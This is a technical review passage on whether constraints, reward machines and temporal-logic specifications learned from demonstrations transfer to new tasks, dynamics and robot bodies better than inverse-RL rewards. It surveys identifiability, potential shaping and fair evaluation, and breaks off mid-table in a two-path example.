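# Do learned constraints and task specifications transfer better than learned rewards?

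## What can be learned from demonstrations, and how is its transfer tested?

In robotics and machine learning, learning from demonstration starts with a recording of a demonstrator (a person or a working control program) performing a task. An algorithm infers from the recording something that a robot or software agent can use later. Some algorithms copy the behaviour. Others infer a reward, a number for each situation that measures how good it is. Still others infer a structured description of the task: a constraint that rules out certain behaviour, a reward machine that tracks the stages of a job, or a temporal-logic formula that specifies what must happen and in what order.

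Many researchers think structured descriptions transfer to new tasks, environments and robots better than rewards do. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how transfer is defined and what prior knowledge each method was given.

### Rewards and constraints

The usual model of an acting agent is the Markov decision process. At each time step t the agent is in a state s, for instance a position in a building, and picks an action a. The dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability that state s′ comes next. The agent collects a reward r(s, a), and its policy π(a | s) is its rule for acting: the probability of each action in each state. It looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

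E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where Σ adds up the time steps, E averages over chance, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the present state and action settle what happens next and what it pays. The history before them plays no part.

A constrained problem adds a cost c(s, a) and a threshold ε. The agent now maximises the same expected return subject to

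E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a constraint hard when the cost budget ε is the lowest cost possible, usually zero, and soft when ε is higher. A soft constraint lets the agent pass through a costly state occasionally, as long as the average cost stays within the budget. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) imposes a hard constraint more directly, by listing the forbidden state-action pairs and removing those actions from the agent's options.

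Most learning algorithms handle the threshold with a multiplier λ. They train the agent on r − λc, measure the cost of the resulting policy, raise λ if the cost is above ε or lower it if the cost is below ε, and repeat. If rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets the constraint with a margin, this procedure has the same optimal value as the original problem. For any given λ, r − λc is just a reward that includes a penalty. But when the problem changes, the algorithm can recompute λ, whereas a fixed penalty may now be too small.

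Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal. There are always many such rewards, including a useless one that is zero everywhere and makes every policy optimal. Inverse constraint learning looks for the cost function that the demonstrator obeyed. If the reward were unknown too, this problem would be even more ambiguous, because many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same demonstrations. Constraint learning methods therefore usually assume that the task reward is known, as Liu and colleagues note. If a competent demonstrator did not take an available route that would have earned more reward, the learner can then infer that a constraint ruled it out.

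### One task written four ways

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a workplace laid out as a grid, where a robot has to fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on the decorations. If a wet floor replaces the decorations, the task needs three labels, which are true-or-false statements about the present moment: *coffee* (the robot is at the coffee machine), *office* (it is at the office) and *wet* (it is on a wet tile). A labelling function computes them from what the robot observes.

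A reward table for this task needs one number for each state. The state must record both the robot's position and whether it has the coffee, because reaching the office should be rewarded only if the robot has the coffee.

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Robot enters the office with coffee (the task ends) | 1 |
| Robot steps on tile (3, 4) or (3, 5) | −5 |
| Anything else | 0 |

When the task is written as a constraint, delivery still earns a reward of 1, but wet tiles are handled by a separate cost, with c = 1 on a wet tile, c = 0 elsewhere, and a limit of ε = 0. The reward for delivering coffee can no longer offset entering a wet tile.

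A reward machine consists of a set of machine states U, a starting state u₀, a set of terminal states F, a transition function δᵤ that maps the current machine state and labels to the next machine state, and a reward function δᵣ. In the coffee task, U contains two states, u₀ (no coffee yet) and u₁ (coffee in hand), and F contains one, "end".

| Machine state | Labels | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
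| u₀ | wet | end | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee, not wet | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | any other | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | wet | end | 0 |
| u₁ | office, not wet | end | 1 |
| u₁ | any other | u₁ | 0 |

The agent chooses its actions using both its grid position and the machine's state, which provides the memory that the position lacks. The machine does not forbid stepping on the wet floor, but a robot that does so loses the coffee reward. A robot with a low γ, which gives less weight to later rewards, might accept a small chance of slipping onto a wet tile to take a shorter route.

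The temporal-logic formula is

□¬wet ∧ ◇(coffee ∧ ◇office).

Here □ means "always", ◇ "eventually", ¬ "not" and ∧ "and". The formula requires that the robot is never on a wet tile and that it eventually reaches the coffee machine and, after that, the office. Each run as a whole either satisfies the formula or does not, and the agent maximises the probability of satisfying it, so finishing sooner earns nothing extra. The formula also bans the wet floor for ever, whereas the state machine stops once the coffee is delivered. To end the ban at delivery, one can write ¬wet U delivered, where U means "until" and the label *delivered* becomes true when the robot reaches the office with the coffee.

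The reward table identifies two tiles by their coordinates. If the cleaner mops somewhere else tomorrow, the table will be wrong, but the other three descriptions will still be right, provided that the labelling function labels the new puddle correctly. A table written with labels, giving −5 for *wet* wherever it occurs, would also still be right. So some of the advantage that people credit to structure may come from the labels. The distinction between the forms is also not very sharp, because a reward machine with a single state can express any Markov reward, as Toro Icarte and colleagues point out.

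### The claim and its history

The first claim that something learned from demonstrations transfers well was about rewards. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem of recovering a reward from behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes their reason for wanting the reward, which is that it, rather than the policy, is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, a policy such as "turn left at the copier" doesn't help an office robot once someone moves the copier, but a robot with the reward can plan a new route.

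Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) later turned the same argument against rewards in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*. They compared an environment to the input of a computer program, the reward function to the program and the policy to its output. Ideally the same program would work on every input, but they argued that reward functions seldom do, because people have to retune the numbers when the environment changes. They proposed a variant of temporal logic instead. They wrote their formulas by hand, so their claim was about the language people use to state tasks and left open how well a machine could learn such statements.

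Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, showed how to learn true-or-false specifications, which they call an "easily transferable formalism" and contrast with scalar rewards. In their example, a grid with lava and recharging tiles, a reward learned by a standard IRL method leads the agent around the lava to a charger. After they remove one charging tile, the same reward with the same discount factor makes a path through the lava the best one. This single small grid, chosen to make the point, shows that such failures happen but not how often. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a reward learned under one dynamics comes with no guarantee under another, even a very similar one.

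The argument for constraints is that some rules hold whatever the agent is trying to do. Kim, Swamy and colleagues, in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot, which should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, add that if a rule is expressed as a penalty, one cannot tell whether the demonstrator took a detour to avoid the penalty or because the detour served the task. By 2024 the idea had become fairly common, and *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) describes transfer to tasks with other goals and rewards as a remarkable advantage of learning constraints.

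If a rule is the same everywhere, as this second argument assumes, then a correct statement of it transfers by definition. Experiments are still needed to test whether an algorithm can learn the rule from demonstrations without also learning parts of the original task. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) reports that the success rates of several constraint learners fell drastically when the robot met new objects, apparently because the learned constraints still contained parts of the old task. For a long time, few studies tested transfer. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that earlier studies mostly applied their learned constraints in the same environment where they had learned them.

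### What changes, and what the agent keeps

"Transfer" covers at least four kinds of change between the source setting, where the learning happened, and the target setting, where the agent uses what was learned.

The task reward may change, as when the robot now has to deliver mail but the floor is still wet. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests this in a driving simulator. They learn constraints from cars that turn left or right at a crossing, then reward the agent for driving straight on.

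A transfer test may change the layout and the objects, as when the puddle moves. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) tests transfer to a new grid of the same size, with a different start and goal and with the coloured and constrained squares moved.

The dynamics may change between learning and testing, as when a vehicle's wheels have worn smooth but the map is the same. Lindner and colleagues learn in a grid where the agent makes a random move with probability 0.2 and test in one where it always moves as intended. In the driving simulator, they replace very defensive surrounding drivers with very aggressive ones for the test.

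Finally, the embodiment may change, meaning the body with its joints, sensors and limits on force and speed. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies a constraint learned with a simulated four-legged "Ant" to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a simple point-shaped robot. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeats these tests and argues that, because traffic rules apply to every vehicle, relearning them for each one would be wasteful.

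Experiments often make two of these changes at once. The point robot has a new body and also a new reward, for circling its starting place at a distance of ten units. Yue and colleagues double the chance of a random move in their four target grids, from 0.05 to 0.1, and at the same time raise the reward at the goal from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15. If a method fails in such a test, the result alone does not reveal which change broke it. (A new body nearly always brings new dynamics too, so those two are hard to separate even in principle.)

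Transfer results also depend on what the agent keeps. It may keep only the specification and train a new policy for the target task. Or it may also keep trained policies, or skills for parts of the task, which can save a great deal of time even if the specification doesn't help. *FORM* (2025) concerns reward machines that refer to properties of objects, such as "yellow", instead of individual objects. Its transfer experiment takes a machine learned for visiting all the yellow checkpoints and applies it to tasks with four and six of them. The agent with reuse gets both the old machine and the old policies, while the comparison agent gets neither, so a faster start can't be attributed to the machine alone. Isolating the machine's effect would require a third agent with the old machine and new policies.

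Reusing demonstrated policies can work as well as learning constraints. Lindner and colleagues include a baseline that learns nothing new and picks the best demonstrated policy for each new reward. In their grid environments, this baseline matched the learned constraints when only the goals changed, but it became unsafe when the dynamics changed. In the driving simulator, it did much worse on the new task.

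### How to measure transfer

The most informative single measure is the return relative to the best safe policy. This is the return of the agent's policy in the target, divided by the highest return any policy can earn there without breaking the true constraint. A score of 1 is ideal, and a score above 1 means the policy breaks the constraint. Suppose γ = 0.95 and the dry route to the office is four steps longer than the route across the wet floor. A robot that crosses the wet floor scores 0.95⁻⁴, or about 1.23.

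A low score may have several causes, so experimenters also measure violations, either as the share of steps or runs that break the rule or as the total cost. A soft constraint is violated only when the average cost exceeds the threshold, so a single visit to a costly state does not count as a violation.

Counting constraint violations is not enough to test transfer, because a robot that never moves commits none. Yue and colleagues describe the trivial solution of blocking every action that strays from the demonstrated paths, which is safe but useless for anything new. In driving experiments by Lindner's group, when the optimiser finds no policy inside the learned safe set, the car falls back on a default controller that stands still before the crossing. This is also safe, but gives a return of 0. The group reports how often this happens, and other studies should too.

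A learned constraint that forbids safe behaviour is over-conservative. Lindner and colleagues measure the damage as policy regret,

max G(π) over the truly safe policies − max G(π) over the policies that the learned constraint allows,

where G is the return under the new reward. The measure makes sense if the learned set lies inside the true one; otherwise an unsafe policy can make the regret look small or even negative. The symptom can be quite stark. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, agents under the constraints from two baseline methods earned less than an agent trained with no constraint at all.

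Yue and colleagues also define transferability formally. They take the behaviour that is optimal in the target under the true cost, score it with the learned cost, and compare that score with the best score available under the learned cost. The learned cost is "ε-transferable" if the gap is at most ε (here a tolerance, unrelated to the threshold). A large gap means that the learned cost penalises acceptable behaviour.

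The last measure is training time saved, or how much sooner an agent reaches a given performance than one that starts from scratch. It is more limited than the others because an agent may learn faster with a reused specification and still end up no better.

### What a fair comparison needs

To compare how well constraints and rewards transfer, both methods should learn from the same demonstrations. In the grid experiment of *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, the agent with transfer learned faster and reached a better reward than the agent without. But it had 50 demonstrations from the old grid and 50 from the new one, while the other agent had only the 50 from the new grid. The result is good evidence for keeping old data. It provides little evidence about whether that data is better used to learn constraints or rewards, since no agent carried over a learned reward.

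Both methods should also have the same prior knowledge, and the literature is most uneven on this point. An ordinary IRL algorithm receives no reward. A constraint learner usually receives the true task reward, and the method of Chou and colleagues also needs the dynamics. If the constraint then transfers better, this extra information may be the reason. One remedy is the "Known Reward IRL" baseline of Lindner's group, which receives the demonstrators' rewards and learns only a shared penalty on top; the group's own constraint learner doesn't use those rewards. Another is the comparison in Yue and colleagues, where both methods receive the reward r and one learns a cost while the other learns a correction to add to r. Labels count as prior knowledge too, since an algorithm given the label *wet* already has most of the relevant information about the floor.

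Next, the agent should train a new policy in the target under either form, with the same optimiser and effort. If one side retrains and the other runs its old policy, the experiment compares retraining with not retraining. When the task reward changes, a complete learned reward still contains the old goal, so a robot with a reward for fetching coffee would not be expected to deliver mail. The reward side therefore needs the new task reward plus whatever part of the learned reward was meant to carry over.

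Finally, experimenters should test both methods on targets that they did not use for demonstrations or for choosing penalties, thresholds and discount factors. The targets should also differ from the source in a way that could expose a mistake. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* tests a cup-avoiding robot with new starting points and goals. The robot avoids the cups, but they have not moved, so a constraint that only encoded their positions would also pass.

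## How well do learned scalar rewards transfer?

Structured specifications are worth the extra trouble only if they transfer better than rewards learned from the same demonstrations, and how well those rewards transfer varies widely. In one recent experiment, agents trained on a learned reward reached more than 90% of the demonstrator's return in new combinations of body and goal, but in another, a learned reward failed to train a second agent even on the original task. Much of the difference depends on what the algorithm received besides the demonstrations.

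### Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

The rewards that fit one policy in one environment may even be infinite in number, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, never changes which policy is best. Potential shaping causes more trouble. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, its "potential", and change the reward to

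r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential except Φ(s₀) is added once and subtracted once. (If the run ends, the final state has potential 0.) So every policy's return from s₀ falls by Φ(s₀), and the best policy is still the best. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 1999 theorem that changes of this kind are the only ones, apart from rescaling, guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when the dynamics are unknown.

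*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) shows that some changes to a reward don't affect the demonstrator's policy, so no number of demonstrations from the same setting can distinguish the original reward from the changed one. Potential shaping is one such change, and changing the reward at unreachable states is another.

### How a learned reward absorbs the dynamics

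Suppose a robot stands at a junction with two buttons. In the source building, the left button takes it to the coffee machine and the right button takes it to a cupboard. The robot earns a reward of 1 at the coffee machine and 0 at the cupboard, and then the run ends. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The demonstrator presses the left button.

Now suppose the potentials are 0.9 for the junction, 1 for the coffee machine and 0 for the cupboard, and the algorithm stores one number for each state and action.

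| Situation | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Junction, press left | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Junction, press right | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 |
| Coffee machine | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Cupboard | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |

In the source building, both rewards favour the left button by 0.9. After an electrician swaps the wires, the true reward is 0.9 for pressing right and 0 for pressing left. The learned reward still subtracts 0.9 for pressing right, whatever that button is wired to, so a robot that plans perfectly with this reward presses left and ends up in the cupboard.

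The cancellation above works under any dynamics, as long as the algorithm computes the shaping term from the state the robot reaches. The problem came from storing the term for each button, because the stored values depended on the old wiring.

The potentials are a natural choice, because each is the highest return available from its state. With them, the learned reward becomes the "advantage", which measures how much worse an action is than the best one. Fu and colleagues show that a straightforward form of adversarial IRL converges to this kind of reward. In several of their experiments, this reward merely encouraged the agent to mimic the demonstrator, even after they changed the environment.

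*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) considers what a learner should do when its only information comes from one demonstrator in one setting, and sorts existing approaches by their attitude to risk. The optimistic approach uses any reward that fits the demonstrator's behaviour. The pessimistic approach picks the policy that does least badly under the most unfavourable reward that fits, which is hard to compute and can be too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli instead minimise the average loss over the rewards that fit, and prove that this is equivalent to planning with the average reward, or centroid. The usual way to weight this average, with equal weight for all rewards between −1 and 1, favours some policies over others before any demonstrations are seen. They correct this bias, which gives the centroid a simple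 form. If the demonstrator always acts optimally, the centroid is 1 for the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 for every other action there.

With this reward, the robot at the junction would also press left. Lazzati and Metelli's simulations are only slightly bigger, on ten-by-ten grids. In one, the demonstrator walks right for a few cells and stops, and in the target grid the arrow actions work in reverse. The agent replays the demonstrated actions as far as it can. So if all policies are treated as equally likely beforehand, an agent using the average reward from a single setting does little more than copy the demonstrator, which learned rewards were supposed to improve on. To do better, the learner needs an assumption about the reward or more varied data.

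### Rewards that depend only on the state

One such assumption is that the reward depends on where the agent is, not on what it does there. Under this assumption, a learner can explain the press of the left button only by giving the coffee machine more reward than the cupboard, and that ranking is still correct after the electrician's visit.

Fu and colleagues built the assumption into adversarial IRL, which trains two models against each other. One, the discriminator, learns to tell the demonstrator's steps from the agent's, and the agent learns to fool it. The discriminator computes the probability that a step is the demonstrator's as

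D = exp f / (exp f + π(a | s)), with f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g is the candidate reward and h has the form of a potential. During training h can take up the shaping, and afterwards one discards h and keeps g. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g equals the true reward plus a constant. By a second theorem, if a state-only reward yields the optimal policy in the source environment, it does so under all other dynamics too, provided the source dynamics connect the states well enough to separate a function of the present state from a function of the next state.

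To test the method, they trained demonstrators on a known reward and hid it from the algorithm. In random environments with 16 states and four actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward. To test transfer, they learned a reward in one environment and used it to train a new policy in another with very different dynamics. The state-only rewards still produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while methods that ignored shaping failed.

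This is a success for scalar rewards, but the theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, which excludes many tasks. If a robot should use little force or save electricity, for example, its reward depends on its actions. A state-only reward can't express that, and the theorem doesn't apply.

### Demonstrations under several dynamics

Another remedy is to watch the demonstrator in more than one setting. If the wires are swapped and the demonstrator then presses right, that choice refutes the learned reward in the table, which favours left in both buildings.

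*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) states a condition under which two demonstrators suffice. They share a reward but face different dynamics, T and T̃, or different discount factors, γ and γ̃. Both are slightly random, in that they choose better actions more often but not always. Any two rewards that fit the first demonstrator then differ by w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) for some function w of the state, which is potential shaping again. If both rewards also fit the second demonstrator, the same difference must have the same form under the other dynamics:

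w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′) for all s and a.

The pair of settings is "value-distinguishing" if this can hold only when w or w̃ is constant. Any two rewards that fit both demonstrators then differ by at most a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies in a task that never ends. With 100 states and ten actions, there are 1,000 equations for 200 unknowns, so there will usually be no other solution if the actions have sufficiently varied effects in the two settings. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also covers learning from several demonstrators.

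Villin and colleagues propose an algorithm for choosing the dynamics under which to collect demonstrations. They point out that a robotics laboratory can easily alter the mass or friction of an object, while every demonstration takes up a skilled operator's time. The algorithm first goes through all the available dynamics in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly selects the dynamics under which a demonstration would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that matter for transfer. After n rounds, the worst loss over the available dynamics shrinks roughly as 1/n, however many dynamics there are to choose from. For dynamics outside that set, the loss shrinks at the same rate but may level off above zero. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable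 reward.

The guarantee depends on which measurements of states and actions the designer supplies as features, and the algorithm learns only their weights. The guarantee also requires knowing how random the demonstrator is, and a wrong guess adds an error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal.

### When the new dynamics are similar

Many changes in practice are small, such as a worn tyre or a slightly heavier cup. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves two results for demonstrators who act somewhat randomly. A reward learned from one demonstrator transfers to small changes in the dynamics, and a reward learned from two demonstrators under sufficiently different dynamics transfers to any dynamics. The proofs use the angles between the directions in which each setting leaves the reward undetermined.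 Transfer is better when these angles are wide between two source settings, because each setting then determines what the other leaves open, and when they are narrow between a source and its target, because what the source leaves open then hardly matters in the target.

The second result seems to conflict with *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which offers no guarantee even for very similar dynamics. The size of the potentials probably explains the disagreement. Suppose a change in the dynamics moves 1% of the probability from one next state to another, with γ = 0.9. The stored shaping term is wrong by at most 0.009 if the potentials lie between 0 and 1, but it may be wrong by 9, enough to outweigh a true reward of 1, if they lie between 0 and 1,000. Demonstrations alone don't limit the potentials, so a guarantee for similar dynamics needs a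 limit on the size of the reward from another source.

Ren and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, work out how fast performance declines in a simple class of problems with several agents. The next state is a weighted sum of the present state and everyone's controls, plus noise, and each agent minimises a quadratic cost. ("Cost" here means a reward with its sign reversed, not a constraint.) They infer the costs from the agents' equilibrium, in which none of them can gain by changing policy alone. If the dynamics and the inferred costs are each off by at most ε, then for N agents and T time steps the loss is of order

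ε T⁶ (Nξ²)^(order T²),

where ξ is a number above 1 that bounds the size of the quantities in the problem. The loss grows in proportion to ε, which is reassuring, but the factor in front is enormous. With three agents and 20 steps, it contains a number above 3 raised to a power of the order of 400. The formula therefore tells us about the shape of the decline for small errors and next to nothing about its size.

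In Ren and Kamgarpour's simulation of a crossing with three cars, the median loss grew linearly up to an ε of 0.075 and faster above that. They then inferred costs for three small wheeled robots on a laboratory floor, measured how the wheels responded on other surfaces, and used the old costs to compute a new policy for each surface.

| Surface | Average loss over 10 runs | Change in dynamics (ε) |
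|---|---|---|
| Laboratory floor (source) | 0.77 | 0 |
| Paper | 2.46 | 0.195 |
| Fabric | 6.13 | 0.618 |
| Wet floor | 42.25 | 2.81 |

On the first three surfaces, the loss rises almost exactly linearly with ε, by about 8.7 per unit. Extending that line would predict a loss of about 25 on the wet floor, where the robots did not move at all because their wheels slipped. The inferred costs may not have caused this failure, since a robot with slipping wheels would presumably have failed under the true costs too.

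These results depend on knowing that the cost is quadratic and on measuring the new dynamics before planning. The bound also covers only games without constraints. Extending it to constrained games would require bounding the error in the multipliers as well, and their equations may have several solutions.

### A reward can fail in the setting it came from

The rewards discussed so far were at least correct in the source setting. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) asked the more basic question of whether a new agent can learn the demonstrated behaviour from the final reward in the same setting.

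They split the reward into a known part for the task and an unknown "common sense" part for how to behave in any task. Their experiments use a simulated robot arm from Meta-World, a collection of manipulation tasks. The common sense part rewards moving the end of the arm at a speed of 0.8 in one version, and keeping the total size of the action near 3 in the other. Neither rule refers to an object or place, so the true reward transfers perfectly by construction.

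First they learned a reward from 60,000 recorded runs of a single task, reaching past a wall. The agent trained alongside the reward learned the right speed, but a new agent trained on that reward afterward did not, even though the task and target position were the same. The correlation between the learned and true rewards was only 0.18. Two other tasks gave similar results.

Potential shaping can't fully explain this, since the dynamics had not changed. The training procedure is a more likely explanation. It updates the reward and the policy in turn, so at each step the reward only has to push the current policy a little closer to the demonstrator. A new agent starts with quite different behaviour, and the procedure doesn't ensure that the final reward is useful for training it.

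The next experiment used five target positions within one task. The learned reward now worked for new positions, where agents reached 82–93% of the desired speed and 90–92% of the desired action size. On other tasks, agents reached only 20–50% of the desired speed and 43–63% of the desired action size. An agent with no common-sense reward reached 40% and 52%, respectively, on the task of the final experiment. Compared with that, the reward learned from one task seems to have contributed little or nothing to the others.

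The final experiment used six tasks with five target positions each, and tested the reward on a task that was not among them.

| Training on the unseen task | Speed (0.8 desired) | Success | Action size (3 desired) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True common-sense reward | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
| Task reward only | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
| Adversarial IRL for the whole reward | 0.11 | 67.5% | 1.30 | 63.5% |
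| Learned common-sense reward | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |

The learned reward closed about three quarters of the gap in speed between the task-only agent and the agent with the true reward, and 86% of the gap in action size. Its correlation with the true reward rose to 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for action size. Adversarial IRL did badly even though it also received demonstrations of the test task. However, it had to infer the task reward, which the successful method was given.

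Unlike a constraint, a common-sense reward has no threshold or multiplier, yet it transferred to a new task once the learner had the true task rewards and enough variety in its training tasks. If a constraint learned from many tasks transfers well, that variety may be much of the reason. Glazer and colleagues argue that a common-sense reward is more general than a constraint, because it can discourage a robot from wasting electricity without forbidding it to use any. But they tested only two very simple rules on one robot, so the result doesn't show that a reward can capture everything a kitchen robot should avoid.

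### New arms, new objects and new combinations

*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) adds another kind of structure. Its method, REDS, learns a reward from videos that people or programs have divided into subtasks. Opening a door, for example, consists of reaching the handle and then pulling the door to its goal. Each subtask comes with a short written instruction, and the number of the current subtask serves as a rough stand-in for the true reward, since it rises as the robot completes more of the job. REDS fits its reward to these numbers using a distance measure that ignores differences in shaping and scale. It also learns to recognise the current subtask from the images, so nobody has to label subtasks when a new agent trains.

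To test transfer, the group trained REDS on opening a door and on opening and closing a drawer. They then used the reward, without further training, to teach new agents to close a door and to close a window, changing only the written instruction. Over four runs, these agents did as well as or better than agents with a REDS reward trained on the target task. To test transfer to a new robot body, the group trained REDS on videos of a Panda arm taking an umbrella out of a stand, then used the reward to train an agent that controlled a Sawyer arm. The group reports these results as learning curves, and tested the change of body on a single task with two rather similar arms.

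The rewards were useful but not very accurate. On four Meta-World tasks, their distance from the hand-written rewards was between 0.47 and 0.54, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 once shaping is removed. REDS had trouble with small visual changes, such as a table leg turning as the robot screws it in, and its developers expect difficulties when the background or camera angle changes a lot. It also needs someone to define the subtasks. Like a reward machine, it tracks the stages of a job, so its success is partly evidence that structure helps.

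*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) studies transfer to a target that combines familiar parts in a new way. In its HalfCheetah environment, a simulated two-legged runner has to walk or run, forwards or backwards, with only its front leg working, only its back leg, or both, which makes twelve combinations. The algorithm gets a full demonstration for nine of them and is tested on the other three. It learns two summaries of each state, one for the dynamics and one for the goal, and rewards the agent for resembling the demonstrator in both.

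Across four such environments, agents reached 93–97% of the demonstrator's return in the new combinations. In three of them, the researchers also tried a single joint summary of dynamics and goal, and scores fell from 93–96% to 27–59%, so keeping the two separate helps. In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to feed a person, give them a drink or scratch an itch while avoiding a pillar. The method succeeded in 62% of runs in new combinations, compared with 31% for the best competing method.

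These numbers rely on a lot of help. The environment tells the algorithm which dynamics and which goal apply, and it assigns each state to one of 20 phases of the movement, by rules that the researchers wrote separately for each kind of dynamics. The algorithm also sees part of the answer, namely 20% of the states from a demonstration in the target combination. In HalfCheetah, reducing that share to 10% lowered the score from 95% to 53%, and at 5% it was 27%. With no target states at all the score was 4%, and the competing methods did no better. (Transfer without any target data is outside the scope of the work, as Gui and colleagues say.)

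One competing method learns no explicit reward and only matches the demonstrator's states, and with the same help it reached 88–90% in the four environments. So the target states probably account for much of the success that one might credit to a transferable reward. ConTraIRL also trains its policy for the target while still learning the reward. Nobody has yet trained a new agent from scratch on the finished reward, a test that the single-task rewards of Glazer and colleagues failed.

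## Why might a constraint survive a new reward when a penalty does not?

In the experiments of Glazer and colleagues, the agent added a common-sense reward to its task reward. An algorithm can also learn a constraint as a penalty added to a known task reward. In the source setting, this works at least as well as learning a cost with a multiplier. But when the task reward changes, a fixed penalty deters the agent only if it still exceeds what the agent would gain by violating the constraint.

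### Learning a constraint without a multiplier

Constraint learners usually solve three nested problems: training the policy π, adjusting the multiplier λ and, outermost, changing the cost c so that it separates the agent from the demonstrator. Kim and colleagues write this as

max over c, max over λ, min over π of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc),

where J is the expected return and π_E is the demonstrator's policy.

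*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) points out that λ and c appear here only as the product λc. If the learner can represent every positive multiple of each cost function it can represent, it can learn λc directly, and a separate search over λ is unnecessary. The two nested problems that remain are those of ordinary IRL with a known task reward added.

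The experiments used five simulated robots, including an Ant, a two-legged Half-Cheetah and an inverted pendulum. Most of the hidden rules forbid a range of positions. The basic version of the method clips the learned penalty to between 0 and 20. A fuller version replaces the clipping with a term that keeps the penalty near zero wherever the demonstrator went. It also estimates future reward and future penalty separately, and periodically resets the last layer of the networks because they may otherwise get stuck on what they learned early in training.

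The baseline was a standard constraint learner that has a multiplier. The methods were compared on return up to the first violation and on the share of episodes with any violation. Across all five robots, the basic version broke the rules less often than the baseline, and its return was about the same or higher. The fuller version had significantly higher return on all four summary statistics and significantly fewer violations on three of them. In another test, 20%, 50% or 80% of the Half-Cheetah demonstrations broke the rule. Both methods still kept violations near zero, and the fuller version's advantage in return was significant only at 20%.

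The two methods trained their policies with different algorithms, which weakens the comparison. When Hugessen and colleagues rebuilt the constraint learner on their own training algorithm, none of the six settings they tried did well on all the robots. Results for individual robots also varied a lot between runs. The experiments are good evidence that a learner can do without the multiplier in the source setting, but weaker evidence that the multiplier does harm there.

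None of these experiments involved a new task. The group argues that nothing is lost in transfer, because the learned penalty is the same function as the learned cost, up to scale, and so can be treated as a cost in the new task and given a new multiplier there. The multiplier that their method removes from learning is then needed again for transfer. Their argument does not address what happens if the penalty is carried over unchanged.

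### Two paths to the goal

Yue and colleagues start with a small example in which an agent can reach its goal by two paths. The path with the higher reward runs through an unsafe state, and the demonstrator takes the safe path. A learner that knows the task reward can explain this choice by putting a penalty of 1 + β on the unsafe state, where β is any positive number. In the target, the reward for the unsafe path is β higher than before, and the reward for the safe path is β lower.

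| | Unsafe path | Safe path | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, task reward only | 2 | 1 | unsafe path |
| Source, with the penalty | 2 − 1.1 = 0.9 | 1 | safe path |
| Target, task reward only | 2.1 | 0.9 | unsafe path |
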